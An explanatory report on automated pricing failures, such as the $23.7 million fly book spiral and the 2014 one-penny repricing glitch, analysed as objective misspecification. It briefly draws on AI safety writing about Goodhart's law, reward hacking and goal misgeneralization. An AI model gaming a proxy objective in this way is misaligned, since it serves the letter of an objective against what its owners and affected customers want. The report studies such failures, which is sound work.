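# Failures of automated pricing systems and what they show about misspecified objectives

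## How an automated price is set

Automated pricing, also called algorithmic pricing, uses software to set or recommend prices. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026) point out in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* that companies have done this for decades. Airline fares are a familiar example. Two practices often accompany automated pricing. Dynamic pricing changes a price over time as demand, supply or rivals' prices change. Personalised pricing gives different customers different prices for the same item at the same time. Neither requires software. A cinema that charges more on Saturdays, for example, is using dynamic pricing. The subject matters beyond retail because the public can see the results of the instructions these systems follow, and some of the resulting prices, such as $23.7 million for a textbook, were ones that no seller had wanted.

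Firms guard their pricing methods, so every estimate of how many use such software is rough. The most useful recent estimate is from the Bank of England, which asked more than 1,600 British firms about their pricing over the three months to January 2026. Lombardelli and Patel (2026) report in *This time it's personal* that 21% used algorithms, including AI, to adjust prices in response to data on demand, capacity or competitors. The firms' plans would raise that share to 31% within a year. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher, which Durbin and D'Innocenzio cite, 28% of over 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries said they used AI to optimise prices in real time.

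Other researchers infer adoption from job advertisements or price data. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, found that the AI share of pricing jobs in American job advertisements rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and that large firms were much more likely to adopt AI. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) counts sellers as algorithm users if their prices correlate with competitors' prices above a threshold of 0.3, which gives an average of 31% of sellers per product keyword. That test is loose, since two shops with the same wholesaler may change their prices together without using software. The surveys and the price data cover different populations, so it is probably a coincidence that their figures all fall between a fifth and a third.

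### The parts of a pricing system

The OECD background note *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes how a fairly complete system works. The software forecasts demand from data on prices, sales, stock and customers' responsiveness. It estimates how various prices would affect a business goal, allowing for how competitors may respond, and then applies the best price in real or near-real time.

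The business goal in that sequence is the objective, the quantity or rule that the system pursues, such as revenue, profit, market share or "stay just below the cheapest rival". People choose the objective, and the software has no other record of what they wanted. A price can therefore meet the objective exactly and still be one the owner would reject. This failure is known as objective misspecification.

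The model of demand estimates how much will sell at each price. Its central number is usually the elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by one per cent. Some of the most common systems have no model of demand.

The inputs are the data the system receives while it runs, such as recent sales, remaining stock, days until departure, rivals' prices, and sometimes a customer's location or browsing history. A rival may also use pricing software, so its price may be a minute-old response to the seller's last price.

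Price bounds are a floor and a ceiling that the price may not pass, whatever the algorithm computes. Amazon offers marketplace sellers a free tool that changes prices by rule. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, a seller sets a minimum price but need not set a maximum. If the seller sets no maximum, Amazon keeps the offer from going significantly above recent prices. Because this ceiling rises with recent prices, it should stop a sudden jump better than a slow climb.

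Someone also has to decide what happens when the computed price hits a bound. For *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built an experimental pricing dashboard, modelled on commercial ones, that lets the seller choose whether the price then goes to the maximum, goes to the minimum, or stays put. If the seller picks "go to the maximum" for the floor, the price can fall step by step to the minimum and then jump to the maximum.

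The update cycle is how often the system recomputes prices. Economists call the expense of changing a price a menu cost, after the reprinting of restaurant menus, and digital prices have brought it close to zero. Lombardelli and Patel show the effect in British hotels, where the share of room rates that change at least once a month rose from around 15% in 2005 to roughly 80%. Supermarkets with electronic shelf labels typically still update prices on a schedule, often weekly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) repeats press reports that the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018, or 144 times a day.

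The last part of the process is human intervention. People may approve each price, override some of them, or only monitor the system and stop it if necessary. Sellers using Amazon's tool choose which products it covers, can start and stop its rules at any time, and can view a 30-day history. Other pricing tools have an auto-accept setting, which applies recommended prices without a person approving each one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) tested the effect of allowing overrides in a laboratory market. Some participants who adopted a pricing algorithm had to let it make every decision for a whole game, while others could override it and did so repeatedly.

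The number of prices a system sets limits how closely staff can oversee it. Barron's reports in *Companies Are Using AI to Set Prices. Watch Your Wallet* that the chief executive of the cruise line Royal Caribbean has said AI manages "15 million price points" a day there, displacing human revenue managers. That is more than 170 a second. Staff can set bounds for such a system and sample its output, but they cannot review every price.

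### Five kinds of system

A rule-based repricer is software that changes a seller's prices by rule, usually in response to rivals' prices. Amazon gives one seller's offer the prominent place on a product page, called the Featured Offer or "Buy Box", and much repricing aims to win that spot. A typical rule might undercut the seller who holds the Buy Box by one cent, and keep the current price if no other seller holds it. Such a rule uses no forecast and no model of demand. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe rule-based tools as far more common in online retail than tools that learn. Their dashboard has simple parts but allows 67,068 distinct strategies with only nine permitted prices.

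Revenue management software forecasts demand and recommends or sets prices for limited stock such as seats, rooms or flats. The stock is perishable: an empty seat earns nothing once the plane has left. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, 2026) recounts how airlines have long used this kind of pricing to shift demand from one time to another. Suppose one seat remains, a customer will pay $100 today, and the forecast gives a 40% chance that a late traveller will pay $300. Holding the seat is worth $120 on average, so the software should set the price above $100. A wrong forecast can lead to a bad price even when the objective is sound. If the true chance is 20%, holding the seat is worth only $60 on average, and refusing the $100 was a mistake.

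Surge pricing adjusts fares over minutes. When ride requests in an area exceed the available drivers, Uber's software raises the fare, which deters some passengers and encourages more drivers to come. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) notes in *Dynamic pricing tips for businesses* (2025) that people sometimes use "surge" for dynamic pricing in general. The narrower meaning is more useful because it distinguishes ride-hailing surges, which respond to a current shortage, from airline pricing, which relies on a forecast.

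A learning algorithm starts with little or no knowledge of demand and learns by trying prices. It sets a price, observes the profit, adjusts the price, and repeats. The basic version is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler must divide his time between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines he has hardly tried (exploration). A seller has the same problem with prices, because a week at $40 reveals the profit at $40 but not what $35 would have earned. Most laboratory work uses a related method, Q-learning, which can also take into account circumstances such as the last prices charged. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing, so simulations built on it may not reflect how real pricing systems behave.

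The newest kind is the language-model agent. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, receives a description of the market and an instruction in ordinary prose, and outputs a price or a pricing rule. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested such models as advisers that human sellers could consult and as sellers competing with each other. These agents differ from the other kinds in how their objective is stated. A repricer follows an explicit rule, whereas an instruction like "maximise long-run profit" leaves the model to interpret "long-run" and determine which means are acceptable.

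### Two sellers, worked through

What rivals do to each other's prices is easiest to see with numbers. Take two sellers of similar but not identical goods, say two brands of coffee, and let their costs be zero. Each seller's sales in a week are

q = 100 − 2 × (own price) + 1 × (rival's price).

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) includes a linear demand model. In a version with round numbers, a seller who raises the price by 1 loses two sales. One of those buyers goes to the rival and the other buys nothing.

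Write p for the seller's own price and r for the rival's. With no costs, profit is p × (100 − 2p + r). For any given r, profit first rises with p and then falls, and the peak is where its slope, 100 − 4p + r, equals zero. So the seller's best reply to the rival is

p = 25 + r/4.

The Nash price is the price at which no competing seller gains by changing its own price alone. Each seller's price is then the best reply to the other's. The sellers are identical, so they charge the same price, p = 25 + p/4, which gives p = 33.3. Each sells 66.7 units and earns about 2,222. A seller that changed its price alone would earn less, for example 2,133 at a price of 40 or 2,200 at 30.

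Suppose one company owns both brands. If it charges p for both, each brand sells 100 − p units and earns p × (100 − p), which is highest at p = 50. This is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each brand then sells 50 units and earns 2,500. The price is 50% higher than the Nash price, and buyers purchase 25% fewer units.

Two separate sellers would both be better off charging 50 than 33.3, but each has a reason to charge less than 50. If seller A cuts its price from 50 to 49, it loses 1 on each of 50 units, or 50 in total, and gains two extra sales at 49, worth 98. A comes out 48 ahead. One of those sales came from B, which loses 50, but A does not count B's loss. If B stays at 50, A does best by cutting its price to 37.5.

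| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Monopoly price | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| A shaves the price | 49 | 50 | 52 | 2,548 | 2,450 |
| A gives its best reply | 37.5 | 50 | 75 | 2,812.5 | 1,875 |

B earns 1,875 at a price of 50 when A charges 37.5, so B will not stay at 50 for long. B's best reply to 37.5 is 34.4, A's best reply to that is 33.6, and both prices approach 33.3 as the replies continue. Keeping both prices at 50 requires something more, such as an agreement or a credible prospect that a price cut this week will reduce earnings the next.

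A supra-competitive price is any price above the Nash price, which is 33.3 in this market, so 40 and 50 are both supra-competitive. The sellers charge 33.3 under full competition even though they have no costs, because some coffee drinkers will pay extra for the brand they like. If the goods were identical and every buyer chose the cheapest, competition would push the price down to cost. A high margin alone is therefore not evidence that competition has failed.

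Real sellers do not have the formula. A learning algorithm that tries 40 while the rival is at 33.3 records a profit of 2,133, worse than before. If the rival happens to try 40 in the same week, the algorithm records 2,400, and it cannot tell from that number alone how much of the effect came from its own price and how much from the rival's. Bichler and colleagues observe that such algorithms were designed for environments that do not react to the learner's choices. A rival that is also learning does react, and where prices then settle depends on which algorithms the sellers use.

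## What counts as a misspecified objective

An objective is misspecified when a system with a sound picture of the world meets the objective, but whoever set it would reject the result. Pricing systems can also fail because the code contains a bug or the demand forecast is wrong. Any of these faults can produce the same bad price, which is all that customers see, so the definition needs a test that tells them apart.

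### Goodhart's law and later versions

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his sentence and say that later writers have stretched it, perhaps until its meaning is unclear. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

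Suppose a hotel manager notices that the hotel makes the most money in weeks when it is full, so she tells the pricing software to maximise occupancy. The software cuts room rates until every room sells, and full weeks stop being profitable. Before the software targeted it, occupancy was a good proxy for profit (a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal) because strong demand raised both. Cutting rates to fill rooms raises occupancy without raising profit.

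Manheim and Garrabrant call this a causal Goodhart effect, because acting on the proxy breaks the mechanism that tied it to the goal. They describe three other variants, and pricing offers an example of each:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Say a seller tries ten prices that would each earn 1,000 a week on average, and chance moves weekly profit by a standard deviation of 100. The best of the ten will show about 1,154 in the trial, on average, and 1,000 afterwards.
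- Extremal: the proxy moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. An estimate of demand from prices between $9 and $11 may be useless at $30.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy. Drivers who know how surge pricing works could log off together, so that the software registers a shortage and raises the fare.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the distribution of very large gaps determines whether pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or damages it (the strong form).

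*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the process went wrong, using a cleaning robot as its example. The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective, so that it would do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its vision. Or the designer may have a sound way to judge the robot's work that is impractical to use often. Or the objective may be right and the robot's beliefs wrong, because its training data were poor or its model too simple. For pricing, the most important distinction is between a wrong objective and wrong beliefs.

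In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state the problem more broadly, starting from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems always run on misspecified objectives. They are mainly concerned with catastrophe from very capable systems, but they add that most known cases have been benign and that changing the objective typically resolves them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a formal criterion, under which a proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective.

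Under the definition at the start of this section, an objective is misspecified only if the system pursuing it reaches a result that the owner would reject. If any difference between the objective's ranking of prices and the owner's were enough, almost every commercial objective would be misspecified, since no formula ranks all possible prices exactly as an owner would.

### Three questions

Three questions, taken in order, separate the possible faults.

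1. Did the system do what its makers wrote it to do? If not, the cause is a bug or a data error.
2. Would a correct model of the world have prevented the harm under the same objective? If so, the cause is model error.
3. Would the party who set the objective reject the result? If so, the objective was misspecified. If not, the system served that party at someone else's cost.

The coffee seller from the earlier example shows how one price can lead to any of these answers. Here the rival charges 40, and each unit now costs the seller 20. At a price of p, the seller sells 140 − 2p units and makes a profit of (p − 20) × (140 − 2p). Profit is highest at a price of 45, where the seller would sell 50 units and earn 1,250. The software instead charges 35, sells 70 units and earns 1,050. There are at least four possible explanations for the software's lower price.

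An employee may have made a data error by leaving the cost field blank. The software read the blank as zero and maximised p × (140 − 2p), which peaks at p = 35.

The software may use the right cost but a wrong estimate of demand. Suppose the seller has charged 30 for months and sold 80 units a week. The software's estimate fits that point but assumes that each increase of 1 in the price loses four sales, when the true figure is two. Estimated sales are therefore 200 − 4p, and estimated profit, (p − 20) × (200 − 4p), also peaks at 35. With the right estimate, the same objective would have led to a price of 45, so this is model error. The property company Zillow, which bought homes at prices based on software forecasts, is a well-known candidate for this category.

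If the data and the estimate are both right, the owner may have told the software to maximise revenue while wanting profit. Revenue is p × (140 − 2p), which is again highest at a price of 35, and knowing more about the customers would not change that price. The owner still rejects it, so the objective was misspecified. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) repeats a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "hackable" if one of two policies scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true goal. Revenue meets this definition because it is higher at 35, while profit is higher at 45.

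Finally, the owner may have wanted to take customers from the rival and thought they were worth 200 a week, in which case nobody on the seller's side made a mistake. The rival now sells 55 units instead of the 65 it would otherwise have sold.

This report treats a wrong value as a data error if someone could have looked up the correct one, and as a model error if the software had to infer it. A wrong unit cost is therefore a data error, while a wrong inference about how customers will respond to a price is a model error.

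The test is also hard to apply to learning algorithms, but for a different reason. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can learn an undesired goal from a correct specification if that goal happened to earn good results in training. For example, a pricing algorithm might train on months in which heavy traffic to a product page always meant eager buyers, and learn to raise the price when traffic rises. If a news story then sends thousands of curious people to the page, the algorithm raises the price even though none of them wants to buy. The written objective, profit, was correct. This case is closest to model error, because more varied training data would help and a new objective would not. However, it does not fit that category exactly, because the algorithm may contain no separate model of the world to correct.

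### Whose goal is the standard

The answer to the third question depends on whom you ask. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* defines a misaligned AI system as one whose behaviour diverges from what its "developers or users intended". In pricing, the developer is often a software vendor and the user a seller, and they may want different things. The buyers and the platform that hosts the sale also have interests.

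The two coffee sellers in the earlier example had no costs, a Nash price of 33.3 and a monopoly price of 50. In this illustration, each seller tells its software to maximise its own long-run profit, and both programs settle at 50. The vendor takes 1% of its clients' revenue, and the marketplace wants as many orders as possible. Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

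| Party | What it cares about | Both charge 33.3 | Both charge 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Joint profit | 4,444 | 5,000 |
| Vendor | 1% of revenue | 44 | 50 |
| Marketplace | Units sold | 133 | 100 |
| Buyers | Buyers' surplus | 4,444 | 2,500 |

The objective worked well by the standards of the sellers and the vendor. The marketplace would reject the result, and so would the buyers, who lose more than the sellers gain. Calling the outcome "misspecified" without saying for whom therefore hides the disagreement. RealPage, whose rent software allegedly aligned the rents of competing landlords, is accused mainly of serving its customers at tenants' expense.

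The definition judges an objective by the standard of the party who set it, but that party can be hard to identify. A seller who installs a tool and never changes its default has adopted the vendor's objective, perhaps without knowing what it is. It is then reasonable to ask the third question separately for the vendor and the seller. If only the seller would reject the price, the objective is misspecified for the seller, though the product may be working as the vendor planned.

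A public standard is harder to apply, because the public has no single goal and did not write the instruction. Amodei and colleagues use the economic idea of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. They argue that the real aim of avoiding side effects is to avoid harming others, since a side effect that everyone likes need not be avoided. A high price is a more direct harm than a broken vase, their example of a side effect, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. Whether the public should object depends on what else the price does, such as drawing in more supply.

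### Hard cases

In November 2025 MediaWorld, the Italian subsidiary of the electronics chain MediaMarkt, offered its loyalty card holders an iPad Air for €15 instead of the usual €879. *Retailer mistakenly sells iPads for $17, later demands returns or extra payment* (Ngo, 2025) dates the offer to 8 November. According to heise's *Italy*, buyers who ordered online received a confirmation after about half an hour, then paid at a shop and took the tablet home. Eleven days later the company emailed them to say they could either keep the iPad by paying the full price less €150 or return it for a refund and a €20 voucher.

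MediaWorld told the Italian edition of Wired that the price was a "clearly recognizable technical error" and "economically unsustainable". If that is correct, the test stops at the first question. But the company had a legal reason to describe the error this way, because Italian law can void a contract over an error that is fundamental and recognisable. A consumer lawyer told Wired that the size of the discount, about 98%, would not be enough to prove that buyers should have recognised a mistake.

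heise gives no further detail on the cause, but a guess shows where the category ends. Suppose an employee meant to take 15% off, which would have made the price €747, and typed 15 into the field for the price. The software would then have carried out its instruction perfectly. It would still be a data error, because MediaWorld would need to correct one entry and could leave the aim of the promotion alone. A price floor would have caught the mistake, although bounds can go wrong too. SlashGear's *Retailer Accidentally Sells iPads For Dollars, Begs Customers For Returns* recalls how the clothing site 6pm capped every item at $49.95 for six hours in 2010, which cost its sister company Zappos more than $1.6 million.

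A seller who wants extreme prices in a disaster presents the opposite problem. Imagine a shop in a flooded town with 20 generators that cost it $500 each and normally sell for $700. After the storm, the pricing software sells all 20 at $3,000. The owner, who had hoped for exactly this, makes a profit of $50,000, compared with $4,000 in a normal week. The code worked, the forecast was accurate and the owner approves. By the owner's standard the objective was not misspecified, though many people would call the result a failure of the algorithm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue more generally, about far more powerful systems, that AI aligned with people's goals still leaves a risk that some of those people will use it to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise lists misuse and misalignment as separate areas of risk.

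If the same software set the same price for a national chain that would gladly have given up $46,000 to stay out of the newspapers, its objective would be misspecified. An owner may be pleased with a price at first and regret it when the story appears, so a fair version of the third question asks what the owner would have said while setting the objective, if someone had shown them the price and its consequences. Even if the owner minds only the publicity, the objective is misspecified because it left out something the owner cares about. The buyers' complaint is a separate matter, and software that serves the owner better may not help them.

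Fixed pricing rules that optimise nothing are harder to classify. Two such rules produced the $23.7 million textbook price, each setting one seller's price from the other's. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as something that optimisation causes, so on a strict reading the textbook is not an instance of Goodhart's law. It can still be a case of objective misspecification, because a rule can be an objective too. Both programs did what their owners had set them to do, but neither seller wanted a price that no reader would pay. Even a perfect model of the book's readers would not have changed the outcome, because a rule such as "charge a fixed percentage more than the rival" does not use one.

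Each seller wrongly assumed that the other's price would not react. This does not count as model error, because the second question concerns only the model that the system uses, and the seller's assumption was not part of the software. People's mistaken beliefs are probably the usual cause of misspecified objectives. Amodei and colleagues also treat feedback loops as a source of bad objectives. In their example, an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still.

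### Is every failure a missing term?

The most serious objection to the test is that a failure's category depends on how the failure is described, since any failure can be attributed to something the objective left out. MediaWorld's system lacked a term against selling tablets at a 98% discount. The seller with the bad estimate of demand lacked a penalty for acting on uncertain forecasts, and the shop with the generators lacked a term for its neighbours' welfare.

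The technical literature gives some support to the idea that any failure can be described as the result of a misspecified objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) attributes negative side effects to leaving out features that seemed irrelevant but turned out to be important. Amodei and colleagues note that even when a system has an imperfect view of the world, some reward function over its actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that any non-trivial proxy can be exploited. If a perfect objective always exists in principle and real ones always fall short of it, then saying that the objective was misspecified doesn't explain any particular failure, because it is true of all of them.

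The categories call for different repairs, and the wrong repair does not last. In the case of the seller with the blank cost field, someone who describes the fault as a missing term might add a rule against prices below 45. The software then charges 45, which seems to solve the problem. The next month, the cost rises to 30 and the best price becomes 50, which would earn 800. The software still reads the cost as zero, so it stays at 45 and earns 750. Entering the correct cost would have produced the best price in both months.

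The seller with the bad estimate can fix it with more evidence. The software predicts 40 sales at a price of 40, but a week's trial at that price would show 60. The same trial would not help the seller that told its software to maximize revenue, because that software already has the correct demand curve and will keep charging 35 until someone changes the objective. Amodei and colleagues make a related concession that their equivalent reward function is often prohibitively hard to use in practice.

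Software engineers have a similar division. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) builds on Zave and Jackson's separation of assumptions about the environment (D), the specification of what the machine must do (S), and the requirements, meaning what people want from it (R). D and S together should guarantee R. When a system fails, engineers can state the assumptions more accurately, change the implementation, or restate the requirements more precisely. These options don't match the three questions exactly. Changing "maximise revenue" to "maximise profit" alters the implementation if the owner had always asked for profit, but alters the requirements if the owner had never thought about the difference.

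Some cases will remain borderline. If a seller's software changes prices too readily on limited data, the seller could collect more data or set the software to make smaller changes, and either might be sensible. A single incident can also have two causes, as when someone mistypes a price and the system has no minimum price. The generator case is different because the owner does not want to fix anything. Change would have to come from outside, through a law on emergency prices, a platform's rules or a competitor who brings in more generators.

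## Pricing rules that react to each other

Many repricers take a rival's price as their only input. If the rival also uses a repricer, each seller's price soon depends on its own earlier price, because the other's software reacts to it. This feedback loop can move prices far up or down even when demand and costs stay the same.

### *The Making of a Fly*

Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* (1992), a classic work on fruit fly development, was out of print by 2011. That spring, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy a copy. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy was listed at $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's blog post *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

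Eisen first suspected a joke, but both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had thousands of customer ratings. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million. He kept reloading the page and found that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. On 18 April the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

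The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the problem. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's, so its rule was probably still running and the price could have dropped without anyone there noticing the problem.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. He thought profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else, as with $9.98 against $10.00. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, since a seller who always charges more than the rival should sell nothing. Some buyers might pay extra for a seller with a longer record of good ratings, but his preferred guess was that bordeebook had no copy. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and resell it, so its price had to cover that purchase. With profnath at $100,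 bordeebook would charge $127.06 and have about $27 left for shipping, fees and profit.

### The combined factor

Neither rule does any harm when the rival's price is fixed. If the rival charges $50 and never changes it, profnath's rule gives $49.92 and bordeebook's gives $63.53, and both prices stay there. A seller who tested either rule this way would have found nothing wrong with it.

Now let the rules face each other, with bordeebook's price at b. Profnath moves to 0.9983 × b, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × b, or about 1.268 × b. Each daily round therefore raises the price by 26.8%, and after n rounds bordeebook's price is

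b × (1.270589 × 0.9983)ⁿ.

Ten rounds multiply the price by 10.78, which takes it from $2.198 million to $23.699 million. This is within $100 of the peak Eisen saw, so he almost certainly read both rules correctly. By the same formula, a starting price of $134.97 would have taken about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million, so the rules may have been running for about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's laboratory looked.

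For any two rules of this kind, prices grow without limit if the product of the two factors is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. In the table, one seller's price starts at $100.

| One seller charges | The other charges | Combined factor | Price after 10 rounds | Price after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × rival | 1.270589 × rival | 1.268 | $1,078 | $14.6 million |
| 0.99 × rival | 1.01 × rival | 0.9999 | $99.90 | $99.50 |
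| 0.99 × rival | 0.99 × rival | 0.980 | $81.79 | $36.60 |

How quickly prices fall depends on how often the sellers update them. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1% per round, a £20 item reaches 1p after 378 rounds. That takes more than a year at one round a day, but less than three days at one round every ten minutes.

A limit on one seller's price is enough to stop both prices. If profnath had set a ceiling of $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12. Similarly, if two sellers with floors of £12 and £10 undercut each other by 1%, the first stops at £12 and the second at £11.88.

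The coffee sellers in the earlier example also react to each other, yet their prices settle. Each seller's best reply was p = 25 + r/4, where r is the rival's price. If one seller raises its price by 16, the rival raises its own by 4, and the first seller's next reply is only 1 higher than it would have been. Each round of replies shrinks a price change to 1/16 of its size, so the change dies out. The 25 comes from what buyers will pay, and it keeps the price from falling to zero. The booksellers' rules contained no number that came from a buyer or a cost.

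### What the booksellers left out

Eisen's record supports treating the book's pricing as a case of objective misspecification. The prices followed the two rules so exactly that a bug is very unlikely, and profnath's reset to $106.23 suggests that it did not want the result. There is no such evidence for bordeebook, but it seems very unlikely that it wanted to offer a book about flies at $23.7 million.

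If Eisen's guesses are right, each program met its objective every day. Profnath had the cheapest new copy even at $2.19 million, and bordeebook's price always covered the cost of buying profnath's copy. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest and to sell the book, but its rule included only the first goal. Being the cheapest had been a good enough proxy for both goals as long as rivals charged ordinary prices. INSEAD Knowledge's *How pricing automation impacting e-commerce*, a business-school article, infers that neither algorithm had price bounds, and Eisen also noted the lack of a "sanity check".

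The spiral also depended on there being only two new copies for sale, which left each seller with one rival to follow. If a third seller had offered a new copy at a fixed $50, and profnath's rule had followed the cheapest rival, profnath's price would have stayed at $49.92. Eisen doubted that his laboratory had found the only spiral of this kind, and expected stranger patterns where more than two sellers followed each other.

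### The penny prices of December 2014

A much more expensive failure drove prices down. RepricerExpress, a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland, sold software that kept Amazon sellers' prices competitive. At about 7pm on 12 December 2014, at the height of the Christmas season, the software began sending Amazon wrong prices, and thousands of items went on sale for as little as 1p.

Shoppers quickly noticed the 1p prices. Martin Le Corre, who sells toys and games, told The Guardian that a competitor rang to ask whether he knew his listings were at a penny, and that by the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders (*Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*). Another seller received an order for 59 mobile phones at 1p each.

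Sellers who packed their own goods could cancel such orders. The serious losses fell on those using Fulfilment by Amazon, which stores sellers' stock and ships orders automatically. Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of orders immediately, but it did not stop every parcel. In a Guardian article that Manchester Digital reprinted as *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*, sellers reported that 1p orders were still leaving Amazon's warehouses on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours later.

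The best-documented loss is from Go2Games, a video games retailer. The company told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that its staff were at their Christmas party when the prices fell. Go2Games would have lost well over £350,000 if every order had gone through, but cancellations and a small stock in Amazon's warehouses prevented about 97% of that loss. Other sellers gave rougher figures. Le Corre said that Amazon had marked more than £30,000 of his orders as dispatched, and Judith Blackford, who sells fancy dress, guessed that she would lose £15,000 to £20,000.

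Cancelling orders also hurt sellers, because disappointed customers left bad ratings and some sellers lost the Buy Box as a result. Amazon told Go2Games that it would not reimburse losses and referred it to the software company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch*. RepricerExpress apologised but had offered no compensation by the following Monday, and some sellers instructed lawyers.

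RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour, but the ones it had already sent stayed on Amazon until someone replaced them. Channel 4 News quotes an 11.08pm email in which the company told clients it was still restoring their original prices. Early on Saturday, the company said this was largely complete.

Nobody has established how many items were affected. The most striking figure, up to 75 million, comes from Feedvisor, a competing vendor, which gave it to Business Insider for *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*. The same article puts the number of sellers at around 2,000. That would average 37,500 items each, which seems high for sellers the press described as mostly small family businesses.

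### An unconfirmed cause

RepricerExpress accepted that its software was at fault, but it does not appear to have later confirmed a cause. In a statement printed in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said only that a problem had caused incorrect prices to go to Amazon and that the company would continue to investigate. Fortune reported that the software "generated a self-reinforcing loop" in which it repriced goods down to a penny, but it gave no source for the loop, and RepricerExpress had not answered its questions. Such a loop would make this the reverse of the fly book case, and INSEAD Knowledge tells the two together as similar stories.

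The evidence for a loop is mixed. Sellers said whole inventories were priced at 1p within the hour. To bring a £20 item down that far, sellers undercutting each other by 1% would have had to do so about every ten seconds. Thousands of unrelated products would also have needed separate price wars at the same time. A single wrong value sent to Amazon would be a simpler explanation. But one customer bought 95 of Le Corre's board games at 99p instead of £12.99, which could be a price that was still falling.

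For the three-question test, whether the software ignored the sellers' minimum prices matters more than whether there was a loop. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that the software was never supposed to charge less than the seller's minimum, and that "somehow, this safeguard was ignored". If so, the failure was a bug rather than an omission in the sellers' rules, whether or not a loop pushed prices towards the minimum.

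### Later failures

A better-documented bug shows that a loop can occur with only one seller. Informed Repricer, another repricing company, described the bug in its post-mortem, *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018). On 3 April 2018 its engineers released a small change to speed up the software. The change left the client's seller ID blank when the software checked who held the Buy Box. The software therefore treated a client who already held the Buy Box as a rival and kept cutting the client's price to win it.

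Here the floor worked, and prices for about 200 users stopped falling when they reached each seller's minimum. The engineers first blamed a strategy setting and released two patches that did not fix the fault. They found the real cause on 9 April, four days after the first complaint, and prices were back to normal the following evening. The clients' objective was sound throughout, so the analysis of this failure ends at the first question.

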